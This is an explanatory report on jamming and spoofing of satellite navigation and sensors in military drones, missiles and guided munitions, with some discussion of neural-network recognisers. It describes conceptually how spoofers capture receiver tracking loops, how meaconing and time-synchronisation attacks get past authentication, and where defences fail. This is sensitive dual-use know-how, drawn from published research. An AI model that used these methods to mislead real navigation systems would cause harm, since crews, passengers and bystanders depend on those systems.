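# Spoofing and jamming of sensors and navigation in military systems that use machine learning

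## What are jamming and spoofing, and where do they meet machine learning?

Jamming and spoofing interfere with devices that depend on outside signals, such as satellite-navigation receivers, radars and radios. Jamming transmits energy that hides the wanted signal, so the receiver gets less information or none. Spoofing transmits a signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, so it reports something false, such as a wrong position or an aircraft that isn't there. Both belong to electromagnetic warfare, the military use of radio waves, infrared and the rest of the spectrum. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026), published by the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for the field, describes the purpose of that use as "to sense, protect, and attack".

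Jamming and spoofing are older than the digital computer. For most of the twentieth century, the equipment behind the antenna used conventional signal processing, which detects, tracks and estimates with equations and thresholds that engineers wrote. In many newer drones, missiles and surveillance systems, a learned component, usually a neural network, does part of that work, and its behaviour comes from training on data. An enemy rarely has access to the network's software, but the network takes its input from a sensor, and anyone within range can send that sensor a signal.

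### The path of a signal through a strike drone

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed, propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead to its target and does not return. Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2, and Ukrainian specialists have taken apart enough wrecks to describe it part by part.

The drone's antenna picks up signals from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, which are extremely weak after travelling about 20,000 kilometres. A receiver amplifies them, filters out other frequencies and measures when each satellite's signal arrived. From those times it computes position and the time of day. The flight controller compares the position with the programmed route and moves the control surfaces. A false signal in the right frequency band takes the same path, which is why much of the defensive effort has gone into the antenna. *From Shahed to Geran*, an analysis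 by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the number of antenna elements rose from four on the early drones to sixteen in 2025. With more elements, an antenna can suppress interference from more directions at once.

The early drones also carried an inertial unit, which according to CSIS kept them near their route when the satellite signal was compromised. Inertial navigation calculates position from measured accelerations and rotations, adding up acceleration over time to get speed and speed over time to get distance. It needs no outside signal, so a radio jammer cannot block it. But a constant error *b* in the measured acceleration grows into a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the estimated position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Designers therefore correct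 the inertial estimate with satellite fixes and rely on it in the gaps between them. They usually combine the two sources with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weights each source by its expected error.

A second path starts at a camera lens. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, described an "MS" series drone that Ukrainian forces shot down in June 2025. It carried an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for AI and video work. Ukrainian military intelligence said that the computer could compare the camera's images with preloaded models to guide the drone or select a target automatically. In such a system, the lens focuses light on a detector, which turns it into a grid of numbers. Image processing adjusts the contrast, and a recogniser marks the part that resembles a target. A tracker then follows the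 mark from frame to frame while the autopilot steers to keep it centred. Engineers call this last stretch of the flight "terminal guidance".

According to CSIS, by early 2026 Geran drones of every series also carried radios that relay one another's signals. These radios let an operator in Russia watch live video and redirect the drone, in which case the operator, rather than software, recognises the target.

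Interference enters a system through its external inputs, and the learned component, if there is one, usually comes several processing steps later. Conventional processing may weaken or reject a false signal before it reaches any network, or may pass it on in a form that looks normal. The table lists the inputs that a drone or missile may have.

| Opening | What it supplies | Interference that can enter | Where a learned component may sit |
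|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-navigation antenna | Position and time | Jamming, spoofing, rebroadcast signals | Software that combines sensors or watches for interference |
| Visible or infrared camera | Images of targets and terrain | Laser light and other strong light | Target recogniser, tracker, matching of images with a stored map |
| Radar seeker | Range and speed of objects, sometimes a radar image | Noise, altered copies of the radar's own pulse | Target recogniser |
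| Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses | A cloud of points in three dimensions | Laser pulses timed to imitate echoes | Object detector |
| Radio link | Video to the operator, commands to the drone | Jamming, false commands | Onboard tracker that takes over when the link fails |
| Accelerometers and gyroscopes | Acceleration and rotation | Sound or electromagnetic energy, at close range | Software that combines sensors |

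It is hard to tell from wreckage how many weapons have a neural network on these paths. In August 2026, Levytska (2026) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* that the S-71 cruise missile contained a Jetson Orin, but Ukrainian intelligence said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. The same agency stated more firmly that the V2U, a smaller Russian strike drone, can search for and select targets by itself, as Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Interfax-Ukraine added that the V2U has a single GPS module and presumably navigates by comparing the camera image with stored photographs of the ground. These accounts come from one party to the war and rest largely on hardware. Conventional software can also compare two pictures, so a powerful computer behind a camera is good evidence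 of automatic image processing but weaker evidence of a particular kind of network.

### Jamming, spoofing, rebroadcast and dazzling

Aviation authorities have written the most careful public definitions of jamming and spoofing, because military interference now affects airliners. *ACI Airport GPS Disruption Best Practices*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines jamming as any interference that degrades or prevents the calculation of position, including accidental interference and solar flares. Deliberate jamming is of most interest in war, but the effect on the receiver is the same whatever the cause.

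The effects of spoofing vary more. *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a manual from the aircraft instrument maker Garmin, distinguishes partial from full capture of a receiver. If the false signals displace only some of the genuine ones, the result looks much like jamming. If they take over the receiver completely and go undetected, the aircraft follows misleading guidance for as long as they last. A failed spoofing attempt may therefore still work as jamming, and an observer who sees only the lost position cannot tell which the enemy intended.

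A spoofer can receive genuine satellite signals, amplify them and send them out again, a technique that *Characterization of the Multipath Situation Under Meaconing* (2026) calls by its traditional name, meaconing. All the signals take the same extra path through the repeater, so a receiver that locks on to them computes the position of the repeater's antenna and a time that is slightly late. Encryption alone does not reveal the rebroadcast, because the code is authentic. A similar technique against radar uses a digital radio frequency memory. According to the Old Crows' glossary, this device captures an incoming radar pulse and returns a modified version, which puts false echoes on the enemy's screen.

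*ICAO EUR/NAT Briefing on GNSS RFI* (Niknejad, 2026) lists the seven classes of spoofing that the International Civil Aviation Organization uses, which range from faulty equipment to coordinated transmitters on the ground and in the air. Two of the classes are "collateral", meaning that the aircraft flew through a signal meant for something else. Much of the spoofing that airliners record near war zones is collateral, and it may be weak evidence of what a spoofer can do to the drone it is aimed at.

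Dazzling a camera means shining a laser into it so that part or all of the image saturates. The affected pixels reach their maximum value and lose any detail they would have shown. Like jamming, dazzling removes information, but the recogniser still receives the image with the bright patch in it and has to produce some output from that image.

### The decibel and the jamming-to-signal ratio

Engineers describe the strength of jamming by the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S, which is the received power of the interference divided by the received power of the wanted signal. The ratios are often enormous, so they state them in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale:

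J/S in dB = 10 × log₁₀ (interference power ÷ signal power)

Suppose a satellite signal reaches the drone's antenna with a power of 10⁻¹⁶ watts, roughly what GPS delivers at ground level, and a jammer's signal arrives with 10⁻¹² watts. The jammer's signal is 10,000 times stronger. Each 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is 40 dB. At 0 dB the two signals would be equally strong. If the drone is ten times as far from the jammer, the interference in open air is a hundred times weaker and J/S falls to 20 dB.

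Whether a system fails does not depend on J/S alone. Satellite receivers can work at a J/S well above 0 dB because they search for a code they already know, and an antenna that suppresses signals from the jammer's direction lowers the ratio before the signal reaches the receiver. Experiments that report J/S at different points in the chain are therefore not directly comparable. A spoofing signal needs a believable form and timing as well as enough power.

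### What a neural network recogniser does

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic. Its input is the numbers that make up an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one number for each class of object that the network can report. Engineers assemble training data, typically many thousands of images labeled with the correct answers, and a training program gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on those examples.

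A trained image recogniser tends to work on images like those in its training data. If none of those images had a patch saturated by a laser, the network was not trained to handle one. A conventional detector has a comparable weakness, because its threshold depends on an engineer's assumption about noise that a jammer can violate, though that assumption is at least written down.

Most recognisers attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to their answer. One common method takes the raw output for each class, raises *e* (about 2.718) to that power, and divides by the total over all classes. Raw outputs of 4 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "background" become about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which give scores of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The scores always add up to 1, apart from rounding, so the 0.94 compares "tank" with the other two classes. It does not measure whether the image was sound, and networks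 can give high scores to wrong answers.

### Interference, painted objects and altered images

Research on deceiving neural networks covers several kinds of attack, and results for one kind do not necessarily apply to another. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, separates digital attacks on images, physical attacks on the scene, and attacks on sensors by spoofing or jamming. The error first appears at a different point in each. In a digital attack, someone changes pixel values inside a computer, so the image file is wrong even though the camera worked correctly. In a physical attack, someone sticks a printed pattern on a vehicle or builds an oddly shaped object, and the network misreads an accurate image of it. Spoofing and jamming corrupt the measurement, so the sensor reports light, echoes or satellite signals that do not correspond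 to the scene.

This report covers only interference with the sensor, though the boundary is not always clear. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, describes lidar attacks in which researchers needed only a few false points because they chose them to exploit the neural network behind the sensor. These attacks still count as interference because the false points enter as laser light, but they use a method from research on altered images.

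The same survey gives a reason to read success rates with care. A disturbance at the sensor matters only if it persists through the later stages and changes what the vehicle does. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues tabulated, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines several sensors. The survey also leaves out vehicles in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering, and all its evidence is civilian.

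### Stop, degrade visibly or fail silently

When its input is false or degraded, a weapon or surveillance system may stop, as when a receiver reports that it has no position. It may degrade visibly, continuing to produce output but with a larger error estimate, a lower confidence score or a warning. Or it may fail silently, producing a wrong output with no sign of error. Silent failure is the most dangerous because neither an operator nor another part of the machine has any cue to intervene.

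The best large count of such events comes from civil airliners. *GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation (Murphy, 2026), gives data from monitoring software on 886 aircraft between June 2024 and May 2025. Of 305,510 flights, about 30% showed symptoms of GPS interference. Of those, 72% lost GPS, which is a visible failure, 19% had position errors and 9% had errors in date or time. The position errors include cases in which the receiver's own estimate of its altitude error had grown large, which is a kind of warning, so the 19% is not a rate of silent failure. Murphy does state that spoofing can produce misleading guidance with no alert. Some aircraft systems cross-check GNSS against other sensors, but designers built these checks for signal faults, and nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. None of the equipment in Murphy's diagram of the aircraft is a neural network, so silent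 failure does not require one.

Niknejad warns that a receiver may appear to have recovered from spoofing while false satellite data and timestamps remain in its memory, and that position errors can return hours later. Only a full power cycle or cold restart guarantees recovery. Niknejad's briefing cites a flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024 whose tracking showed major disruptions after spoofing early in the journey.

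An airliner's crew may notice that the map disagrees with the view from the window, but a one-way drone flying without an operator has nobody to notice. A warning is then useful only if another part of the drone acts on it, for instance if the navigation unit discards the satellite fix and continues by inertial navigation. For a target recogniser, the corresponding warning would be a low confidence score. The designer must decide before launch what score is too low and what the drone should then do with its warhead.

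## How is a satellite-navigation receiver jammed or given a false position?

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position by timing radio signals. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and transmits the time and its orbit, and the receiver measures when each signal arrives. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the travel time gives the distance to the satellite. Jamming stops the receiver from timing the signals, while spoofing causes it to get false timings. Neither needs much power because the satellite signals are weak.

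### Position from arrival times

Each GPS satellite repeats its own code, a noise-like sequence of binary values called chips. The civil codes are public. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it in time until it lines up with the incoming signal, and the size of the shift gives the arrival time. A slower data stream added to the code, called the navigation message, contains the satellite's orbit and the time of transmission.

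The receiver's own clock is far less accurate than the satellites' clocks, so the receiver treats its clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite *j* it has one equation:

ρⱼ = |x − xⱼ| + c·b

Here ρⱼ is the measured distance including the clock error, x is the receiver's position, xⱼ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. Three coordinates and one clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. With a fifth, it can check whether the measurements agree.

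Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022) explain in *Cryptography Is Not Enough* that only the differences between arrival times determine the position. If every signal arrives a microsecond late, the receiver calculates a different clock error b but the same position x. If only one signal arrives late, x shifts in a direction that depends on where that satellite is in the sky. A competent spoofer therefore chooses a delay for each satellite so that all the equations give the same false position. The fifth satellite then does not help the receiver detect the attack, because the false measurements are as consistent with each other as genuine ones.

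### How weak the signals are, and what a 1-watt jammer does

The official US specification of the GPS signals, *IS-GPS-200N* (2022), sets a minimum received power of −158.5 dBW for the main civil signal, at a frequency of 1575.42 megahertz. The unit dBW means decibels relative to one watt, so this is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A radio signal weakens as it spreads out. In free space, between two simple antennas that favour no direction, the received power is

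P(received) = P(transmitted) × (λ ÷ 4πd)²

where d is the distance and λ is the wavelength, 19 centimetres for this signal. Over the 20,000 kilometres from a satellite the loss is about 182 dB. Over 10 kilometres it is only 116 dB, so a 1-watt jammer at that distance arrives at about −116 dBW. The jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is the difference between −116 and −158.5, or about 42 dB, which makes the jammer some 16,000 times stronger than the satellite. Doubling the distance quarters the jammer's received power and lowers J/S by 6 dB, to 36 dB. The specification assumes a receiving antenna with slight gain, so these figures could shift by a few decibels.

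Even without a jammer, the satellite signal is weaker than the noise from the receiver's own electronics. In a band 2 megahertz wide, thermal noise is about −141 dBW, more than fifty times the power of the signal. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) demonstrates this with an inexpensive receiver calibrated on Stanford's campus. The total received power stayed nearly constant all day, however many satellites were in view.

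The receiver recovers the signal by correlation, multiplying the incoming signal by its copy of the code, chip by chip, and adding up the products. The civil code runs at 1.023 million chips per second and the navigation message at 50 bits per second, so each bit spans 20,460 chips. When the copy lines up with a genuine signal, all 20,460 products have the same sign, and their sum grows in proportion to the number of chips. Noise gives products of random sign, whose sum grows only with the square root of that number. In the ideal case, the ratio of signal power to noise power improves by a factor of 20,460, or 43 dB.

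With a J/S of 42 dB, a gain of 43 dB makes the signal only about as strong as the jamming, and a receiver needs a better margin than that. Engineers usually measure the margin as the signal's power relative to the noise in a band one hertz wide. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021), a survey, cites an experiment in which a receiver had 44 dB on this measure without jamming and needed roughly 30 to 35 dB to detect the signal. If the jammer in the example spreads its power over about a megahertz, the margin falls to around 18 dB and the receiver can no longer calculate its position.

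By the same arithmetic, the receiver could tolerate a J/S of about 25 to 30 dB. Perrett (2012), in *GPS Jammer*, a post to a mailing list on precise timekeeping, also put the practical protection from the civil code at about 30 dB. With a clear line of sight, the 1-watt jammer would have to be at least four times as far away, 40 kilometres or more, before the receiver worked again. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth shorten the jammer's range, and a drone's body may partly shield an antenna on its upper side from a jammer on the ground.

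Stronger jammers have been on sale for decades. *Jamming GPS* reports that in September 1997 a Russian company announced one that it said could block civil receivers within 200 kilometres. That December, US military tests in the New York area caused several civil aircraft approaching Newark to lose GPS.

### How a spoofer takes over

Once a receiver has found a satellite's code, it has to follow that code as the satellite and the receiver move. A plot of the correlation against the time shift has a triangular peak where the receiver's copy of the code lines up with the signal. A tracking loop keeps adjusting the copy to stay on that peak, but it does not identify the transmitter that produced the peak.

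Psiaki and Humphreys, in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, describe how a spoofer can take over a receiver's tracking loops without interrupting them. It first matches the genuine signal's code timing and frequency at the victim's antenna, so that the false correlation peak lies directly under the genuine one. It then raises its power until the false peak dominates the loop. Finally, it lets its timing drift, and the loop follows the false peak away from the genuine one. The spoofer coordinates this across every satellite's signal, so the receiver never loses lock and its measurements always agree with one another.

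This method is demanding because the spoofer must receive the genuine signals itself and know where the victim's antenna is, so that it can calculate how those signals look from there. One chip of the civil code corresponds to about 293 metres, and the University of Texas spoofer described below aligned its signals to within a few metres. This is manageable when the target is a hovering drone or the ship carrying the spoofer. A fast drone many kilometres away is harder because someone has to track it precisely.

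In crude spoofing, the attacker does not match the false signals to the real ones. The spoofer may jam the receiver until it loses lock, expecting it to find the stronger false signals when it searches again, or may transmit the output of a signal simulator without jamming first. The computed position or time then tends to jump. Psiaki and Humphreys recount a deliberately careless test on a yacht with a top speed of 16 knots. Its GPS showed it moving at more than 900 knots, 23 kilometres below sea level, on a course that passed beneath Italy and Sicily, and the crew on the bridge easily spotted the attack.

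To keep a false position plausible, a spoofer has to shift it slowly, and how slowly depends on which other sensors the victim can compare with the satellite fix. An attacker who only wants a drone to miss its target may not care whether the position is plausible. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, judged that an inexpensive simulator could not carry out a smooth takeover but could still confuse and disrupt a commercial drone's navigation.

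### Public tests on drones and a yacht

A University of Texas at Austin team carried out the first well-documented capture of a drone by spoofing on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was a Hornet Mini in its standard configuration, a 4.5-kilogram drone of a type that police forces used. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

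The false signals immediately captured the drone's GPS receiver and made its estimated position drift, so the flight controller flew the drone in the opposite direction. In the last three captures, the false signals indicated a climb, so the drone dropped towards the ground while a safety pilot stood by.

The Hornet Mini dropped even though it measured its height only with an altimeter. Its Kalman filter used the GPS vertical speed to predict the height between altimeter readings, so the false GPS data still affected the height estimate. The navigation system had no learned component.

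Shepard and colleagues steered the drone only for short periods, and to do so the operator needed to know its true position to within metres, in real time. They cautioned that fine control of a drone with a spoofer is difficult, although crashing one is not. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) counts a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate the drone's estimated position and velocity, and treats control of its actual flight as a separate problem.

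Civilian drones were still vulnerable to GPS spoofing ten years after White Sands. In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) spoofed popular DJI and Autel models in a closed chamber, but complete control required carefully adjusting the false signals from moment to moment.

In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys took a spoofer aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, and aimed it at the ship's own GPS antennas (*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, 2017). They made the reported position drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, which looked like the effect of an ocean current. Each time the captain corrected for the apparent current, the displayed position stayed within 200 metres of the planned route, but the real ship moved further off it. At 0.5 metres per second, the error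 reaches 200 metres in less than seven minutes.

The researchers then increased the drift to 2 metres per second until the ship was about 700 metres off course, and held it on a parallel track. According to UT Austin, this kind of spoofing triggers no alarms on the ship's navigation equipment. The researchers later tested a check on the recorded data that compared GPS with the compass and the ship's assumed speed. It usually detected the fast drift but missed the earlier, slower stage.

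Both targets had civil receivers and cooperative owners, and the spoofer on the yacht was less than a ship's length from the antennas. The tests are strong evidence that drift-away spoofing works on real vehicles, but they reveal little about its range or reliability against an enemy's weapon. When Psiaki and Humphreys wrote their survey, nobody had confirmed a malicious attack of this sophisticated kind. In June 2017, receivers on ships in the Black Sea gave false positions. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, Humphreys thought the ships had been spoofed as the yacht had, but by a government.

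### The RQ-170 that Iran captured in 2011

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a CIA surveillance drone, with only minor damage to its undercarriage. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's links to its operators, causing it to switch to an autopilot that relied on GPS to fly home to Afghanistan. The engineer said Iran then spoofed the GPS signal so that the drone landed in Iran as if at its base.

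Shepard and colleagues considered the claim "highly questionable" because such a drone should have navigated by encrypted military signals, which are very hard to imitate. Some experts suggested that if the drone was programmed to fall back on civil GPS when it lost the military signals, Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones. Iran could also have rebroadcast the military signals, but a simple repeater would make the drone calculate the position of the repeater's receiving antenna. To match the engineer's story, Iran would have needed an antenna near the Afghan base or equipment that delayed each satellite's signal separately.

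The White Sands test showed that the civil part of the suggestion is feasible for a small drone, but none of these researchers had evidence that the RQ-170 had such a fallback. UT Austin wrote in *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* that the Iranian episode had underscored the fear of spoofing but had not proven it. A later review, *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms*, still classed the claim as unverified and controversial. The case should not count as a demonstration that anyone has spoofed a military receiver.

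### Defences in the receiver

Psiaki and Humphreys rated thirteen ways of detecting spoofing against thirteen forms of attack. The table gives a selection of their ratings, which are judgements of how likely detection is, not measurements from a common experiment.

| Defence | Simulator without matching | Matched signals from one transmitter | Rebroadcast through one antenna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the measured distances | Low | Low | Low |
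| Sudden jumps and total received power | High | Low | Intermediate |
| Distortion of the correlation peak | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Authenticated navigation message | High | High | Low |
| Encrypted code | High | High | Low |
| Several receiving antennas | High | High | High |

GPS satellites also transmit encrypted military codes that only a receiver with a secret key can predict. A spoofer without the key cannot generate them. However, armed forces must distribute keys securely to every receiver, which is cumbersome.

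A jammer does not need to know the code, because it only has to add energy in the right band. The older military code, P(Y), is somewhat harder to jam than the civil code. It runs ten times as fast, which adds 10 dB to the ideal gain from correlation, but its specified minimum power is 3 dB lower. A jammer can cancel the net benefit of about 7 dB with five times the power.

Encryption does not stop meaconing, in which an attacker rebroadcasts real satellite signals, because their code is genuine. But the copies always arrive later than the original signals, and a receiver with a good clock may detect the resulting jump in the time it calculates.

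Everyone must be able to read civil signals, so Galileo, the European system, authenticates its navigation message instead of encrypting it. The service became operational in July 2025, after public testing. The satellites broadcast short tags computed from the message and a secret key, and release the key only afterwards. Each key is the hash of the next one, Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁), and the hash is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A receiver can therefore verify a new key by hashing it back to an old one, but nobody can work out the next key in advance. A forger who waits for the key to be released is too late to use it, provided that the receiver's clock is accurate to within a set limit, typically 30 seconds.

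*Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on Galileo's signal authentication that falsify the receiver's reference clock and send signals that agree with the false time. All the attacks passed authentication on the two commercial and two experimental receivers the team tested, without breaking the cryptography. The attacker needs access to the source of the receiver's time, such as an unprotected network time service, and a drone with no network connection in flight may not offer that access.

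Motallebighomi and colleagues changed the timing of satellite signals without altering the messages they carried. They received the signals near the victim and retransmitted them with a different delay for each satellite, which took less than 24 milliseconds. A commercial receiver then reported positions up to about 4,000 kilometres away. The team used ordinary signals because commercial receivers could not yet verify signatures. They did not directly test the attack on authenticated signals, but they make a good argument that it would work, because an authentication tag protects the contents of a message and not its time of arrival, which the receiver also needs.

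A receiver can reduce jamming by using an array of antennas. A signal reaches each antenna at a slightly different time, so the electronics can shift and weight the outputs to cancel the jammer's signal. This creates a blind spot, called a null, in the jammer's direction. If a null removed 30 dB in the earlier example, J/S would fall from 42 to 12 dB, which is low enough for correlation to recover the satellite signal. However, an array can form only a limited number of nulls, so jammers in many directions can overwhelm it, and a null may also block satellites close to the jammer's direction. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) warned that size and cost might rule out these antennas on some weapons. CSIS reports sixteen-element antennas on Russia's Geran drones, which suggests that size and cost are now much less of an obstacle.

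Satellites add so little to the total received power that a sudden rise of more than 1 or 2 dB can indicate an attack. A spoofer only slightly stronger than the genuine signals may not cause such a rise, but the genuine correlation peak is then still large enough to distort the false one as the two separate, and a receiver can look for that distortion. A spoofer that uses high power to hide the distortion is more likely to cause a detectable rise in power.

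Reflections from buildings and terrain distort the peak in a similar way, which causes false alarms. The distortion also disappears once the peaks have moved apart, so a receiver that misses the takeover may not be able to detect it later with this check. A very advanced spoofer could transmit an inverted copy of each genuine signal to cancel it, although this requires extremely precise calibration. Researchers have since trained neural networks to detect many of the same signs.

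A receiver with two or more antennas can detect spoofing by checking which direction signals come from. Genuine signals come from satellites scattered across the sky, while a single spoofer sends all of its signals from one place. The receiver finds the direction by comparing the phase of the radio wave at each antenna. Psiaki and Humphreys put the accuracy of that measurement at about a fortieth of a wavelength, or 5 millimetres, which gives the direction to within about 3 degrees when the antennas are 10 centimetres apart. One such system detected spoofing in real time aboard a cruising yacht. Defeating it takes several transmitters in believable directions, which is expensive. The extra antennas also add size and cost to the receiver, and a small drone may have little room for them.

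A receiver that detects a false signal must still recover its true position. Psiaki and Humphreys found much less research on recovery than on detection, and they considered recovery impossible when the spoofer is powerful enough to keep the receiver from picking up the genuine signals. A drone that rejects the false position is then no better off than a jammed one. It must continue on inertial navigation, and its position error grows until the drone finds another reference.

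## What has jamming done to satellite-guided weapons in war?

The public record of jamming in combat mostly covers weapons that steer by satellite navigation and an inertial unit, using conventional signal processing rather than neural networks. This record is the baseline for judging systems that use machine learning, but it is patchy. Armed forces keep hit rates secret, and the figures that become public usually come from someone with a reason to release them.

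In an early case in 2003, Western sources said that Saddam Hussein's government was running GPS jammers from the Russian company Aviaconversiya around Baghdad. The company and the Russian government denied it. In the first week of the war, US Central Command announced that it had destroyed six jammers, one of them with a GPS-guided weapon. This is good evidence that jammers are easy to find, since they give away their position by transmitting. But without hit rates for bombs that flew near a working jammer, it is hard to tell how well the bombs resisted jamming.

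### The Excalibur shell

Excalibur is a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS to coordinates the crew programs before firing. Ukraine used it against guns and armoured vehicles about 24 to 39 kilometres away. In US Army trials in 2014, the shell worked as designed 97% of the time, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. This is not a combat hit rate, but it makes manufacturing faults a less likely cause of the shell's later failures.

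*Russia Counters Some U.S. Weapons in Ukraine* (Gall and Golovin, 2024) reports on a confidential Ukrainian military study of nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired from American-supplied howitzers around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. According to Online.ua's summary of the study, *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, confirmed hits fell from a high of 55% early in 2023 to 7% in July and 6% in August, and the cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. The Washington Post, which broke the story, reported a fall from more than 50% to less than 10% and said the Ukrainian analysts blamed GPS jamming.

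Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told a US House subcommittee of a steeper fall in Excalibur's hit rate, from 70% to 6% in six weeks (Patt (2024), in *Too Critical to Fail*). Patt credited the figure to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence institute, but gave no dates or number of shells. The figure may come from the shell's first use in 2022 or from a different group of guns. The Ukrainian study, which has a known sample and period, found that the decline took about seven months.

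The Ukrainian researchers cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells late in the study and that many of those landed unobserved. The small number of shells cannot by itself explain why the recorded hit rate fell from 55% to 6%. If crews had fired only 50 shells in August and three had hit, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 16%, still far below 55%. Unobserved shells could matter more if the researchers counted them as misses. But if the shell's accuracy had not changed, observers who had seen every shell in January would have had to see only about one in nine by August to record the same fall.

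The cost figures imply a slightly smaller fall in the hit rate. Cost per hit rose 6.3 times, so if the price per shell stayed constant, the hit rate would have fallen from 55% to about 9%.

Other causes probably contributed. Excalibur requires time-consuming calculations and programming, and crews can make mistakes in them. Ukrainian officials also told the Post that guided shells from other countries, including some that do not use GPS, had become less effective, and that they did not know why. GPS jamming cannot explain the decline in the shells that do not use GPS. Russian troops may have moved more often or hidden better, which would make any shell aimed at fixed coordinates less effective.

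Jamming still probably explains most of the fall. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist at RUSI, told The New York Times that Russian systems drowned out the signal that guides the shell, and other GPS-guided weapons got worse in the same months. The newspaper saw one of the two Ukrainian reports and had only a description of the other.

### Why a weapon with inertial backup still misses

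A JDAM (Joint Direct Attack Munition) is a kit that uses a GPS receiver and an inertial unit to turn an unguided bomb into a guided one. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, by Withington, says the bomb can hit within 5 metres of a target with GPS and within 30 metres without it. Ukraine received a version with wings that glides up to 80 kilometres. Within weeks of its introduction in February 2023, some bombs were missing their targets by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres, according to the Post.

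The size of the miss depends on how long the bomb flies without a satellite fix. The ½*bt*² drift from a constant accelerometer error *b* is only part of it. If the fix disappears at time zero, the position error after *t* seconds is roughly

error ≈ v₀t + ½bt² + ⅙gωt³

where v₀ is the error in the estimated speed when jamming begins, *g* is gravity and ω is a constant gyroscope error in radians per second. The last term arises because a drifting gyroscope gives the bomb a wrong idea of which way is down, so it mistakes part of gravity for sideways acceleration. Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS* likewise describes inertial errors that grow with the square or the cube of time. The table works out the two sensor terms for an accelerometer error of one thousandth of *g* and a gyroscope error of one degree per hour.

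| Time without a fix | Accelerometer error | Gyroscope error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 m | 2 m |
| 2 minutes | 71 m | 14 m |
| 5 minutes | 440 m | 210 m |
| 10 minutes | 1,800 m | 1,700 m |

RUSI puts the jamming range of the R-330Zh Zhitel, a Russian truck-mounted system, at up to 30 kilometres. A bomb gliding at 250 metres per second crosses that distance in two minutes, and in that time the accelerometer alone can cause an error of about 70 metres. A bomb that loses its satellite fix soon after release may glide for five minutes and miss by hundreds of metres, about as far as the worst Ukrainian misses. The 30-metre figure must therefore be for a shorter flight or better sensors. A navigation filter can also estimate and subtract the sensor errors while it still has satellite fixes, but a bomb jammed at release has little time to do so.

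Errors of tens of metres matter against small targets. A dugout survives if a 250-kilogram glide bomb lands 30 to 40 metres away, although the people inside suffer concussion, according to *У 2026 році російські КАБи суттєво збільшили точність ударів*, an analysis for the Ukrainian news site Texty.org.ua (Drozdova, 2026).

Encryption does not help against jamming. The Zhitel is a 10-kilowatt jammer, according to open sources. If it put all of that power into the GPS band with a clear line of sight, the jamming-to-signal ratio 30 kilometres away would be about 73 dB. An antenna null that removed 30 dB would still leave 43 dB, more than a receiver can normally tolerate. Such a powerful signal can also draw artillery fire and disrupt Russia's own satellite navigation and radios.

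### JDAM bombs, GMLRS rockets and the GLSDB

The United States delivered improved JDAM kits in May 2023. Russia responded with more jamming, and JDAM hit rates reached their lowest point in July, when Excalibur's confirmed hits fell to 7%. The shared timing supports the view that jamming caused both declines. Even so, the Ukrainian assessments that the Post obtained put the JDAM hit rate above 60% for much of the year. A bomb with a larger warhead can miss by more and still destroy its target, so the difference between the two hit rates does not directly measure resistance to jamming.

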